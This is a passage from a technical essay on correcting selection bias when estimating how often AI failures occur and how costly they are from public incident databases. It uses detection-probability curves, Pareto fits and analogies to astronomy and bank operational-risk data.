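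Even specialists make these mistakes. Loredo found the extra factor in a study of bodies beyond Neptune by Bernstein and colleagues, and admitted to having made the same error in an early analysis of neutrinos from a supernova. He tested how much it mattered by simulating surveys with known true values. With 100 detected objects per survey, the estimates from the wrong formula were off on average, though some landed near the truth by luck. With 1,000 objects, they converged on the wrong value, while estimates from the correct likelihood converged on the right one. More data reduces the random error but not the bias, so a large database makes a wrong formula look more trustworthy than it is.

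### Estimating the number of failures

The likelihood so far describes only the shape of the severity distribution, which is enough for the insurer but not for the regulator or the developer. If the expected number of failures is N, the expected number of entries is Nα. For a Poisson process, the probability of getting *n* entries is proportional to (Nα)ⁿ e^(−Nα). Multiplying this by the likelihood for the shape gives

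L(λ, N) ∝ Nⁿ e^(−Nα(λ)) × product over all entries of ∫ p(dᵢ | s) p(s | λ) ds

The αⁿ from the Poisson term cancels the division by α for each of the *n* entries. The detected fraction, α, therefore appears only in the exponent, so the formula can look as if it lacks a correction. For a given shape, the best estimate of N is n/α. In the example, that is 253 / 0.253 = 1,000 failures.

An analyst who does not care about the total can give N a prior proportional to 1/N, which treats a total between 100 and 1,000 as equally likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. Mandel and colleagues show that averaging over N then recovers the likelihood for the shape alone. With other priors, the number of entries can affect the estimated shape. For example, if the analyst believed in advance that the total was near 1,000, 253 entries would suggest an α near 25%, which is evidence about the severity distribution.

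Gravitational-wave astronomers use this likelihood. *GWTC-5.0* (LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, 2026) applied it to 267 mergers of black holes and neutron stars. The collaborations calculated the detected fraction by adding simulated signals to the search and checking which ones it found.

### The star survey

Mandel and colleagues tried the method on an invented survey of objects that differ in luminosity, the amount of light they give off. The true distribution had many faint objects and few bright ones, and the survey volume contained 100 objects on average. The telescope measured luminosity to within about 5% and detected an object only if its apparent brightness exceeded a threshold. In one simulated universe, it detected 24 objects and missed 80.

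The method used those 24 to estimate the two parameters that set the shape of the distribution, and recovered the expected number of objects with similar accuracy. It also gave the likely luminosities of the objects the telescope missed. To do this, the software treated the missing objects as unknowns. It repeatedly generated possible sets of objects too dim to detect, and summed over the possible numbers of missing objects.

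Getting this much from 24 objects is impressive, but Mandel and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the software the right family of distributions and the exact threshold, and by assuming that every object's distance was known. In their units, an object at distance 2 is visible only if its luminosity is above 4, while one at distance 0.1 needs only 0.01. The survey could therefore detect nearby faint objects, which provide direct evidence about the faint end of the distribution. A database with one fixed threshold for every failure has no such evidence about failures below that threshold.

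### A threshold of $100,000

Suppose a sector has 10,000 AI failures that cost at least $1,000 each, and the losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1. A registry records the exact loss from every failure that costs more than $100,000 and omits the rest.

The share of failures above $100,000 is 100 to the power −1, or 1%, so the registry has 100 entries. Ten of them exceed $1 million, which is 10% of the entries but only 0.1% of all failures.

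For a Pareto distribution, the best estimate of the tail index is one divided by the average of ln(s / minimum), where ln is the natural logarithm. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives this formula in terms of an exponent that is one larger than the tail index. In a typical sample of 100 entries, the average of ln(s / $100,000) is 1. The average of ln(s / $1,000) is larger by ln 100, so it is 5.6.

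An analyst who ignores the threshold will use $1,000 as the minimum and estimate an index of 1/5.6, or about 0.18. From that index, she will calculate that 29% of all failures (1,000^−0.18) are above $1 million. The true share is 0.1%, so her estimate is almost 300 times too high, and the registry's raw 10% would have been closer.

To correct the estimate, she divides the density for each entry by α, which is 100 to the power −a. The result is a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $100,000. The average logarithm is now 1, which gives the correct estimated index of 1. The effect of the division can be seen in a single entry, such as one with a loss between $270,000 and $280,000.

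| | Index 0.18 | Index 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all failures in this band | 0.24% | 0.013% |
| Detected fraction α | 44% | 1% |
| Share of entries in this band | 0.55% | 1.3% |

Losses of this size are 18 times as common among all failures if the index is 0.18 as they are if it is 1. But with an index of 0.18, the registry would contain 44% of all failures, including many larger ones, so losses of this size would make up a smaller share of its entries. One such entry is therefore about 2.4 times as likely if the index is 1, and 100 typical entries are together more than 10 to the power 38 times as likely.

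Ignoring the threshold made severe failures look far too common here, but it can also make the worst losses look too small. Luo and colleagues studied losses whose logarithm follows a bell curve. An analyst who fits that distribution to records that omit small losses will overestimate the typical loss but underestimate how widely losses vary, and therefore underestimate the extremes. In one of their simulations, the threshold hid 10% of the losses. The estimated annual loss that a bank should exceed only once in 1,000 years was about 18,000 units with the corrected fit and about 8,400 with the fit that ignored the threshold.

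### How a small error in the index grows

With 100 entries, the estimated index will not be exactly 1. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is the index divided by the square root of the number of entries, or 1/10 = 0.1. The estimated total is 100/α, or 100 × 100 to the power *a*, so it is very sensitive to the index.

| Estimated index | Failures above $1,000 | Failures above $1 million | Share above $1 million |
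|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,300 | 12.6 | 0.20% |
| 1.0 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.10% |
| 1.1 | 15,800 | 7.9 | 0.05% |

An error of up to one tenth in the index can therefore put the total anywhere from about 6,300 to 15,800. The Poisson variation in the number of entries, about 10 in 100, would change it by only 10%.

The regulator's figure, the number of failures above $1 million, is much more stable because the registry records all of them. The insurer's share varies by a factor of four between the top and bottom rows, and the developer's number of unrecorded failures varies by a factor of 2.5. Both depend on failures that cost less than $100,000, and the analyst has seen none of these.

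Errors in the reported losses also matter. Suppose the registry applies its threshold to the reported loss, and reports are typically off by a factor of about three, as in the earlier example of misreported losses. The registry will have about 194 entries instead of 100, because there are far more small failures to overstate than large ones to understate. The estimated index stays close to 1. But if the analyst still calculates α from the true losses, she will use 1% instead of 1.9% and estimate 19,400 failures.

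Essick and Fishbach demonstrated the same mistake with a simulated catalogue of 65 neutron-star mergers. They calculated the chance of detection from the true strength of each signal, although the simulated detector had selected signals by their noisy strength. This underestimated how many distant mergers the detector would detect, so the fit greatly overestimated how fast the merger rate rises with distance.

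### What the correction assumes

The likelihood multiplies one factor per failure, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the 100 entries were 25 groups of four nearly identical failures, with each group caused by one bug. The registry would then hold about as much information as 25 independent entries, and the standard error of the index would be 0.2. The total could easily be anywhere from 4,000 to 25,000, but the formula would still give the narrower range. Counting by episode removes much of this problem, but it does not remove clusters like the Kosovo cases.

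The correction also requires knowing the detection rule. If a random half of the failures above $100,000 went unrecorded, the true total would be twice the estimate but the estimated shape would still be right, as with the halved detection probabilities earlier. If large losses were also more likely to be recorded than moderate ones, the index would be wrong too.

The analyst must also choose the right family of distributions. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, a 2009 guide to modelling bank losses, points out that the correction treats missing and reported losses as coming from the same distribution. Suppose AI losses follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 above $100,000 but only 0.5 below it. The registry would contain the same kinds of entries as if the index were 1 throughout, so the analyst could not tell the two populations apart, however many entries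 there were. But there would be only 1,000 failures above $1,000 instead of 10,000, and 1% of them would exceed $1 million.

The usual checks do little to reveal a wrong choice of distribution. Clauset and colleagues note that their estimator finds the best-fitting Pareto distribution even if the data follow a different one, and gives no warning. Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2021), in *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, simulated bank losses from a distribution with a heavy tail, meaning many extreme losses, and hid the smallest 2.5%. A standard goodness-of-fit test still accepted a lighter-tailed distribution in 39 of 50 trials.

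Even fitting the correct family of distributions may not be enough to estimate the hidden share of losses accurately. In another simulation, Hadley and colleagues hid the smallest 20% of losses and fitted the correct family to the rest, more than 1,000 losses per sample. In the 860 of 2,000 samples where the fitting software converged, the estimated hidden share averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. When they also used the number of hidden losses, but not their sizes, the average was 20% and the standard deviation about one percentage point. A company would therefore help a lot by revealing only how many small AI failures it had.

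An analyst can also rely less on an assumed family of distributions. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations usually fit both a simple formula and a flexible curve, and compare the results. *A Bayesian algorithm for sample selection bias correction* (Astuti, 2022) uses no family. It combines known selection probabilities with the population's true average, which in practice would come from a separate survey. In 2,000 simulated populations, this reduced the estimation error by 29% on average compared with treating the sample as the population, which is a modest gain given that the selection probabilities were known exactly.

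Finally, *detection has to be possible* wherever the analyst wants an estimate. The registry can never contain a $5,000 failure, so anything she concludes about such failures comes from the Pareto formula. In *GWTC-5.0*, the gravitational-wave collaborations left one range of masses out of their results because they lacked the simulated signals to calculate the chance of detection there. They also gave no merger rate for black holes above 200 solar masses, since it would depend mostly on the model.

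An analyst with the $100,000 registry can likewise redefine the population as failures that cost more than $100,000. She then has 100 failures, 10% of which exceed $1 million, and needs no correction. That would be enough for an insurer whose policies pay out only above $100,000.

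## Modelling how a failure comes to be recorded

A failure reaches a public AI database only if a series of people and programs, most of them unconnected to the database, each pass it on. Its detection probability is the chance that all of them do. These databases have no rule that determines which failures they leave out, whereas a bank writes the rule for its own loss log and so knows which losses are missing.

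### Six stages

Mengesha and colleagues describe this route as a funnel with six filters. They call the first filter "detection", but it is labelled "noticing" in the table below to avoid confusion with the detection probability.

The table uses invented probabilities for two failures that each cost people $2 million in total. In one, an American airline's chatbot promises refunds that the airline won't pay, and customers post screenshots. In the other, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English overcharges borrowers from certain postcodes. Mengesha and colleagues use a model like this as their example of a harm that nobody formally names.

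| Stage | What has to happen | Airline chatbot | Credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Recording | Someone creates a record, and it survives | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.80 | 0.30 |
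| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All six | | 0.52 | 0.003 |

The chatbot failure is about 160 times as likely to enter the database as the credit failure, although they did equal harm. Their chances of passing any single stage differ by no more than a factor of four.

Errors in the analyst's guesses multiply in the same way. If each of the six probabilities is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 5.5. If they all go in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 64.

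Multiplying the stage probabilities is valid only if each one applies to failures that have passed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all failures have a 90% chance of passing each stage and the other half have a 10% chance. Averaged over all failures, the chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying six such stages gives 1.6%. But 27% of failures actually get through, because nine out of ten that pass the first stage are from the 90% group. Someone who measured each stage on a fresh sample of all failures and multiplied the results would make this mistake.

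The capture stage, in which a database picks up a published report, is better documented than most. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit reports they come across while reading, though some use keyword alerts or run searches. Whether the database captures a report therefore depends heavily on what this small group reads.

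Whether a failure is in scope depends on how each database defines an incident. For example, a near miss can be in scope for the AI Incident Database but excluded from a count of the OECD's incidents, because the OECD would class it as a hazard.

### The shape of the detection curve

The analyst next needs a formula for how the detection probability rises with severity. Three common choices are all versions of

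detection probability = c / (1 + (m/s)ᵏ)

In this formula *s* is the severity, *c* is the ceiling, *m* is the severity at which the probability reaches half the ceiling, and *k* sets how steeply the probability rises. A very large *k* gives a sharp threshold at *m*. A moderate *k* with *c* = 1 gives a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when severity is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Setting *c* below 1 makes the logistic curve level off below certainty. The table uses *m* = $1 million and, for the two logistic curves, *k* = 1.

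| Loss | Sharp threshold | Logistic | Logistic with a ceiling of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0% | 1% | 0.6% |
| $100,000 | 0% | 9% | 5% |
| $1 million | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| $10 million | 100% | 91% | 55% |
| $100 million | 100% | 99% | 59% |

A sharp threshold suits a bank's log, but it poorly describes a database built from press reports, which contains some very small harms. Atherton's list of entries for February to April 2026 includes a case in which an AI agent completed a software task that volunteers had set aside for a newcomer to learn from, and another in which a chatbot from the Chinese company Tencent insulted a user who had asked for help with code. Odd failures like these can attract attention without doing much harm, so an analyst may want to add a small floor to the curve.

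The logistic curve without a ceiling implies that a severe enough failure is always recorded, which is hard to defend. If a hospital blames a doctor for a death that software caused, the seriousness of the death doesn't help anyone attribute it to AI. A ceiling of 0.6 leaves the estimated shares of mild and severe failures unchanged, just as halving every probability did. But it raises the estimated number of failures at every severity by two thirds, which matters to a regulator.

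Both logistic curves in the table have nearly levelled off by $100 million. Far below $1 million, they are close to proportional to the loss, so a loss ten times as large is about ten times as likely to enter the database.

If the database records severity in grades, the analyst can assign each grade its own recording probability instead of using a formula. This assumes less about how the probability changes with severity, but five grades require five unknown probabilities, while the logistic curve with a ceiling has three unknowns.

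### Features other than severity

The airline and credit examples differ in almost every feature except severity. According to Mengesha and colleagues, failures are most likely to enter a database if they are sudden, dramatic, novel and obviously due to AI, and if they harm identifiable people who speak English and can make themselves heard. Failures in regulated sectors are also more likely to enter, because official investigations create records. Slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote communities are least likely to enter, especially when someone has a reason to hide them.

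Evidence on the *type of harm* comes from US securities filings, in which listed companies must describe the risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had named the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents in these filings. Companies had named it for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation. They left out the risk type for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, and for 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

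These percentages are not stage probabilities, because all 1,901 incidents had already reached a database and a company that warns of a general risk has not admitted to a failure. Still, the gap between 67% and 2% makes it hard to justify using one disclosure probability for every type of harm.

The company matters as well. Tesla had named the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, Meta before 41%, and Amazon before only 5% (eight of 150). Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size. Journalists probably prefer stories about famous companies, so a company's size could lower the chance of disclosure to investors but raise the chance of news coverage.

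*Language* can delay the recording of an incident for years. In early 2026 Atherton searched news sources in Southeastern Europe for incidents missing from the database. He found, among others, a manipulated video from 2023 that used the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. Local media had reported such cases, but nobody had submitted them to the database.

A simple way to model the effect of a feature, such as language, is to let it change *m*. Suppose *m* is $1 million for failures reported in English and $10 million for those reported only in Albanian. With the logistic curve, a failure that causes a $1 million loss then has a 50% chance of being recorded if it is reported in English and a 9% chance if it is reported only in Albanian. For a $100 million loss, the chances are 99% and 91%, so language matters much less.

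A curve that depends only on severity is an average over these features, and it can change even if nobody changes their behaviour. If half of $1 million losses occur where the press writes in Albanian, the average chance of being recorded is 30%. If the share rises to nine in ten, the average falls to 13%. An analyst can't include every feature, because some combinations would have no entries. It matters most to include features that strongly affect detection and whose mix differs between mild and severe failures or changes over time.

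### When greater severity means less disclosure

All three formulas assume that more severe failures are always more likely to enter the database, but severity can also make a failure less likely to be disclosed. Mengesha and colleagues note that governments suppress some terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that concern for reputation discourages businesses from disclosing AI failures, so nobody knows how often they occur inside companies. A company may try harder to hide a mistake that cost $50 million than one that cost $5,000, because it gains little by hiding the smaller one.

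Atherton's list includes an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the Canadian police after ChatGPT flagged violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia. If true, this shows that a company can keep very serious information to itself. It is weak evidence that severity itself lowers disclosure, because it is unclear whether the seriousness of the chats had anything to do with OpenAI's silence.

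To see how concealment could change the curve, suppose the chance of passing the other five stages follows the logistic curve with *m* = $1 million, and the chance of disclosure falls as severity rises, reaching one half at $10 million.

| Loss | Passes the other five stages | Disclosure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| $1 million | 50% | 91% | 45% |
| $10 million | 91% | 50% | 45% |
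| $100 million | 99% | 9% | 9% |

A $100 million failure is now no more likely to appear in the database than a $100,000 one. An analyst who ignored concealment would assume the database held 99% of the $100 million failures and underestimate their number by a factor of 11.

People can conceal a failure only if they control the record of it. A company cannot hide a robotaxi that floats down a river in front of witnesses. So it makes sense to let the curve turn downwards for harms inside an organisation, such as lost money or leaked data, but to keep it rising for harms in public places.

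### How the curve changes over time

Atherton deliberately searched the Kosovo press in 2026, and six of the fifteen Kosovo entries in his August roundup concern events from 2025. The search therefore raised the detection probability for 2025 failures in Kosovo months after they had happened. This means the detection probability depends on both when the failure occurred and when the analyst downloaded the database.

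A search can change the shape of the curve as well as its height. If an editor's search adds 50 mild entries to the earlier invented database of nine mild, 27 moderate and 64 severe ones, an analyst who still assumes that 0.1% of mild failures enter the database will estimate 59,000 mild failures instead of 9,000. Her estimate of the severe share will fall from 1% to 0.17%, although the failures haven't changed. If the editors mark which entries came from a special search, she can leave those out or fit a separate curve to them.

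Trout and colleagues describe two opposite effects of changing public interest on the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents when the public pays more attention to AI, but each incident attracts less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect that the loss of coverage has a much stronger effect, but they don't measure it.

Trout and colleagues report that between 2023 and 2025, the number of database incidents involving generative or frontier AI roughly doubled while businesses' spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell to 8.7% of their earlier level. They combine this comparison with several others and cautiously conclude that AI is probably becoming more reliable per use. But incidents per dollar would have fallen just as far if the number of failures per dollar had stayed the same and the detection probability had dropped to 8.7% of its earlier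 value.

The OECD reports on its monitor's web page that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but that their share of all AI news has fallen. Journalists may be losing interest in individual failures or writing more about everything else in AI.

Corporate disclosure has also changed, at different speeds for different harms. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings omitted the risk type for 61% of system failures in 2016–19 but for only 19% in 2024–26. For social system harms, the share fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. An analyst can account for this difference by letting *m* and *c* vary by year within each type of harm, with a prior that neighbouring years are similar. Multiplying the whole curve by one factor for each year would miss it.

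### Does selection act on the harm or on the record?

A modeller who knows the curve exactly can still put it in the wrong place in the likelihood, because the right place depends on what people respond to at each stage of recording.

Essick and Fishbach contrast two assumptions about astronomical surveys. One is that detection depends only on the data, which include noise, and the other is that it depends only on the source's true properties. They call the second assumption unphysical because a search program never has access to those properties. Noise that causes a weak signal to be catalogued also makes its measured strength too high.

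People often respond to the harm an AI failure causes before anyone has written a report. For example, a patient notices an injury, or an accountant notices missing money. If a language model rates the severity from press coverage months later, an error in its rating can't have influenced whether the patient complained. It is therefore usually realistic to assume that noticing, attribution and recording depend on the actual harm rather than the rated severity, although the equivalent assumption is unphysical in astronomy.

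Capture and scope are more like astronomy, because an editor of the AI Incident Database sees a report and not the harm itself. If a newspaper reports a $500,000 loss as $5 million, the editor responds to the $5 million figure. Disclosure can depend on the true harm or on an estimate of it. A journalist may cover a failure because the harm is large, or because an early, mistaken estimate made it seem large, and the article then repeats that estimate.

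The OECD's monitor is especially similar to the astronomers' case, because one exaggerated news article can affect both whether its language models accept an event and how severely they rate it.

In the earlier example of a company with 900 mild and 100 severe failures, the editor filed every report that looked severe and a tenth of the rest, and so recorded 19% of the mild failures and 82% of the severe ones.

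Now suppose that the percentages are the same but result from victims and journalists responding to the harm, and that someone rates the entries afterwards. The database again has 253 entries, 171 mild and 82 severe. But only one in ten of the mild entries (about 17) and four in five of the severe ones (about 66) are now rated severe, for a total of 83 instead of 170.

| | Editor selects on the report | People respond to the harm |
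|---|---|---|
| True share of severe failures | 10% | 10% |
| Entries that look severe | 67% | 33% |
| Estimate without the detection curve inside the integral | 10% | 0% |
| Estimate with the detection curve inside the integral | 51% | 10% |

Both columns use the same population, detection curve and rating errors. When people respond to the harm, the correct formula has the detection curve inside each entry's integral. That formula was wrong when the editor chose by reading reports. The formula that was correct for the editor now gives an estimate of zero severe failures.

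### A likelihood for both kinds of selection

In most databases, selection depends on both the harm and the record of it, so the likelihood must account for both. Let g(s) be the chance that a failure of true severity *s* passes the stages where people respond to the harm. Let h(d) be the chance that a record *d* passes the stages where people or programs respond to the record. A failure with severity *s* and record *d* then enters the database with probability g(s) × h(d).

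The probability that a random failure has severity *s*, produces record *d* and enters the database is

p(s | λ) × p(d | s) × g(s) × h(d)

The analyst knows *d* but not *s*, so she adds up this probability over all possible severities:

h(d) × ∫ g(s) p(d | s) p(s | λ) ds

She can move h(d) outside each event's integral because it doesn't depend on the true severity *s*, but g(s) has to stay inside because it does.

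As before, she must divide by the detected fraction. Let H(s) be the average of h(d) over all the records that a failure of severity *s* might produce. The whole detection curve is then g(s) × H(s), and

α(λ) = ∫ g(s) H(s) p(s | λ) ds

L(λ) = product over all entries of h(dᵢ) × [∫ g(s) p(dᵢ | s) p(s | λ) ds] / α(λ)

If g is constant and h is known, the h factors cancel as before, and this reduces to the formula for an editor who selects on the record. Essick and Fishbach start from a more general formula, in which detection may depend in any way on the data and the true properties. They then drop the dependence on the true properties for physical reasons, a step that is often unjustified for AI incidents.

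If h has unknown parameters, dropping it from the likelihood distorts their estimates. In the earlier example, the editor files every report that looks severe. Suppose the analyst knows that 10% of failures are severe but doesn't know the fraction φ of mild-looking reports that the editor files. The detected fraction is α = 0.17 + 0.83φ. Without the h factors, the likelihood depends on φ only through α and is highest when α is smallest, which happens at φ = 0. That estimate is impossible because an editor who filed no mild-looking reports couldn't have produced the 83 mild-looking entries.

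When the h factors are restored, each of those 83 entries multiplies the likelihood by φ, and the best estimate is the correct 0.1. Unknown parameters in g, such as the midpoint and steepness of a logistic curve, must also stay both inside each integral and in α.

The record *d* in h(d) should be what the editor saw. If a language model rates the report after the editor has filed it, the rating error does not affect the selection, even though the editor responded to the report. The analyst can account for this error with a separate table, like the one described earlier, that links the report to its rating.

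### Fitting the recorded distribution and dividing by the curve

A simpler method is to estimate the distribution of true severities among the entries and then divide it by the detection curve. Astronomers disagree about whether this is valid.

Essick and Fishbach warn against fitting and dividing, and they tested it on 805 simulated black hole mergers in which selection acted on the noisy data. The resulting population estimate excluded the true distribution of masses by more than three standard deviations, and the fitted distribution of distances among detected mergers was too narrow. They also warn that the wrong model can match the recorded data exactly, so a good fit does not show that the model is right. With about 100 events, random error may hide the bias.

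*Accounting for selection biases in population analyses* (Rinaldi, 2024) defends the method under stated assumptions. Rinaldi simulated three populations with bell-curve distributions, drew 100 sets of 1,000 observations from each, and recovered the true parameters without detectable bias. He also ran the case that Essick and Fishbach's formulas suggest should be worst, with a million observations, and the estimate still agreed with the truth. But he changed his simulated survey to select events by their true values instead of their measured ones, and he says the method's assumptions don't hold without this change.

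Part of the dispute is about how real detectors behave. Rinaldi objects that in one of Essick and Fishbach's examples, the same data could pass the search on one run and fail on the next, which could not happen in a detector with a fixed threshold. This objection is weak for incident databases, because a busy editor may well file a report one week and pass over a similar one the next.

Rinaldi also blames some of the bias on fitting the wrong family of distributions. If a survey cuts off the lower part of a bell curve, the rest is no longer a bell curve. His result from such data was wrong when he fitted a complete bell curve and right when he fitted a truncated one. Similarly, if losses follow a Pareto distribution and the probability of detecting them follows a logistic curve, the detected losses no longer follow a Pareto distribution, so the analyst would need to fit a flexible curve to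 the recorded severities.

For AI incidents, fitting and dividing can work if selection depends on the actual harm. In the example with 83 severe-looking entries out of 253, correcting for rating error correctly gives 82 severe entries and 171 mild ones. Dividing these counts by the chances of being recorded, 0.82 for severe failures and 0.19 for mild ones, gives 100 severe failures and 900 mild ones, so 10% are severe. When the editor selected on the report instead, the same two steps gave an estimate of 51%.

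Essick and Fishbach's two exceptions, small measurement error and nearly constant detection, also apply to incidents. Even where the method is valid, very small detection probabilities make its estimates imprecise. With a detection probability of 0.1%, nine mild entries imply 9,000 mild failures, but a random variation of three entries changes the estimate by 3,000.

Rinaldi says his method applies straightforwardly in only a few special cases. The full likelihood is the safer default because it can handle selection on both the harm and the record. Where the conditions hold, though, fitting and dividing has a practical advantage for incident data, because researchers who disagree about the detection curve can all divide the same estimate of the recorded distribution by their own curves.

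### How large the error can be

Suppose the natural logarithm of severity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the median failure costs $50,000. The recorded severities contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical record is off by a factor of about 2.2. Suppose also that the probability of detecting a failure is proportional to its severity, as it nearly is at the lower end of the logistic curve.

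Selection that is proportional to severity moves a bell curve of log severities upwards by an amount equal to its variance, and leaves its width unchanged. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.)

If selection acts on the harm, it shifts the distribution of true log severities up by 1.5² = 2.25. The rating errors then widen the distribution but don't shift it further. The median recorded severity is therefore $50,000 × e^2.25, or about $474,000.

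If selection depends on recorded severity, it applies to the wider bell curve of recorded values, whose variance is 1.5² + 0.8² = 2.89. The median recorded severity is then $50,000 × e^2.89, or about $900,000. Failures with overstated severity are now more likely to be included, so recording errors also raise the median.

The two medians differ by a factor of e^(0.8²) = e^0.64, or about 1.9. An analyst who sees a recorded median of $474,000 and wrongly assumes selection on the record will estimate a true median of about $26,000, when it is $50,000, and will estimate that 0.8% of failures cost more than $1 million, when 2.3% do. The opposite mistake would give an estimate of about $95,000, nearly double the true median.

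Collecting more entries would not reveal either mistake, because the recorded values have the same bell shape and width under both assumptions, so both fit the database equally well. The analyst has to choose between them using what she knows about how people notice, report and file failures.

The size of the error depends strongly on how accurate the records are.

| Standard deviation of the log error | A typical record is off by a factor of | The median is off by a factor of |
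|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 1.15 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The last row shows the same error as the earlier example, where reported losses were off by a factor of about three. The bias shrinks if the detection curve is less steep, and it disappears above saturation, where a more severe failure is no more likely to be recorded than a less severe one.

When selection depends on both true and recorded severity, only the selection on recorded severity causes this shift. Suppose the probability of detection is proportional to the square root of the true severity times the square root of the recorded severity. An analyst who assumed that selection depended only on true severity would overestimate the median by a factor of e^0.32, or about 1.4. If she doesn't know how much selection depends on each, she can fit the model under each extreme and report the range. For a recorded median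 of $474,000, the estimated median ranges from $26,000 to $50,000.

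## What the reports cannot reveal when the chance of detection is unknown

An analyst who has only the database might try to estimate the detection curve and the severity distribution together. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston tried this with bank losses, which also reach the public mainly through the press and the courts. Their results look sensible but depend on assumptions that analysts can't confirm from the reports alone.

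### Publicly reported bank losses

*Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) used two commercial databases of losses from fraud, lawsuits, errors and similar causes. The vendors, OpRisk Analytics and OpVantage, recorded losses above $1 million that they found in news reports, court filings and company filings. Half of the reported US losses exceeded $6 million, and 1% exceeded $300 million.

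The economists gave each loss an invisible threshold of its own, and assumed that the loss becomes public if it exceeds that threshold. The thresholds vary because disclosure depends on the type of loss, on any lawsuits and on the whims of executives and reporters. Let x be the natural logarithm of the loss in millions of dollars, so that x is 0 at $1 million. The model has one formula for the losses and one for the chance that a loss becomes public:

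f(x) = e^(−x/b) / b

G(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − τ)))

According to the first formula, the logarithms of the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean *b*. That is the same as a Pareto distribution of losses with a tail index of 1/b. The second formula is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Its midpoint is at τ, and β sets its steepness. The likelihood is

L(b, β, τ) = product over all reports of f(xᵢ) G(xᵢ) / ∫ f(x) G(x) dx

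The integral is the detected fraction, α. This is the formula for selection on the harm when the records contain no errors.

The two databases gave almost the same estimates. The scale *b* was 0.64 in one and 0.66 in the other, which means a tail index of about 1.5. In both, a loss of $86 million had a 50% chance of becoming public. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues put the chance at 10% for a $5 million loss and 80% for a $500 million loss. In the raw data, 1% of losses exceeded $300 million, but after correcting for these differences in the chance of becoming public, 1% exceeded only about $20 million.

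The 10% and 80% figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. They follow from the printed formula for G, with β at about 0.8. But with that curve, the model predicts that 1% of reported losses exceed about $100 million, when the true threshold is over $300 million. Dividing by β instead of multiplying raises the prediction to about $296 million and brings the predicted median much closer to the data, so the software probably divided by β. In that case, a $5 million loss has about a 3% chance of becoming public and a $500 million loss about 90%. The $86 million midpoint and the corrected $20 million stay the same.

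A small error in *b* can greatly change the estimate of how much capital a bank needs. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues simulated a bank that has 60 losses a year above $1 million. To survive all but one year in 1,000, the bank would need $600 million in capital if *b* is 0.55 and $4 billion if *b* is 0.75. The standard error of *b* was 0.07 or 0.08, so both values are within about one and a half standard errors of the estimate.

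### Larger losses or different reporting?

Reported losses differed between lines of business by more than chance would explain. To find out whether the losses themselves differed or only the reporting, the economists fitted the model twice more, first letting the reporting curve vary between business lines while severity stayed the same, then the reverse. These are the results for two business lines in the OpVantage data.

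| Assumption | Result | Trading and sales | Retail banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reporting differs | Loss with a 50% chance of becoming public | $187 million | $68 million |
| Only severity differs | Level that 1% of losses exceed | $33 million | $15 million |

Neither version fitted significantly worse than a model in which everything could vary. So trading losses may really be larger than retail losses, or small trading losses may be less likely to be reported in the news. A bank deciding which business to expand would want to know which explanation is correct.

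De Fontnouvelle and colleagues hoped that larger databases would settle the question. They could in their model, because a Pareto distribution of severity and a logistic curve for the chance of detection affect the reports in slightly different ways. If the detection curve had a slightly different shape, the two effects could not be separated with any amount of data.

### The trade-off between the tail index and detection

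Suppose severity *s*, measured in multiples of the minimum, follows a Pareto distribution with tail index *a*, and the detection probability is c × s^γ. If γ = 0, every failure has the same chance of entering the database, and if γ = 1, the chance is proportional to severity. A logistic curve has almost exactly this form far below its midpoint.

The density of the Pareto distribution is a × s^(−a−1). As long as γ is smaller than *a*, the detected fraction is

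α = ∫ c s^γ × a s^(−a−1) ds = c × a / (a − γ)

Each entry then contributes this factor to the likelihood:

[c s^γ × a s^(−a−1)] / [c a / (a − γ)] = (a − γ) × s^(−(a−γ)−1)

The right-hand side is a Pareto distribution with tail index a − γ, and the constant *c* has cancelled. The recorded index therefore gives only the difference between *a* and γ, not their separate values.

| True tail index | γ | Recorded index | Share of failures above 1,000 times the minimum |
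|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001% |

The three populations produce the same reports, but the share of extreme failures is 1,000 times as large in the first as in the last. A million more entries would give a precise estimate of the recorded index, 1.000, but would not help the analyst determine which row is right.

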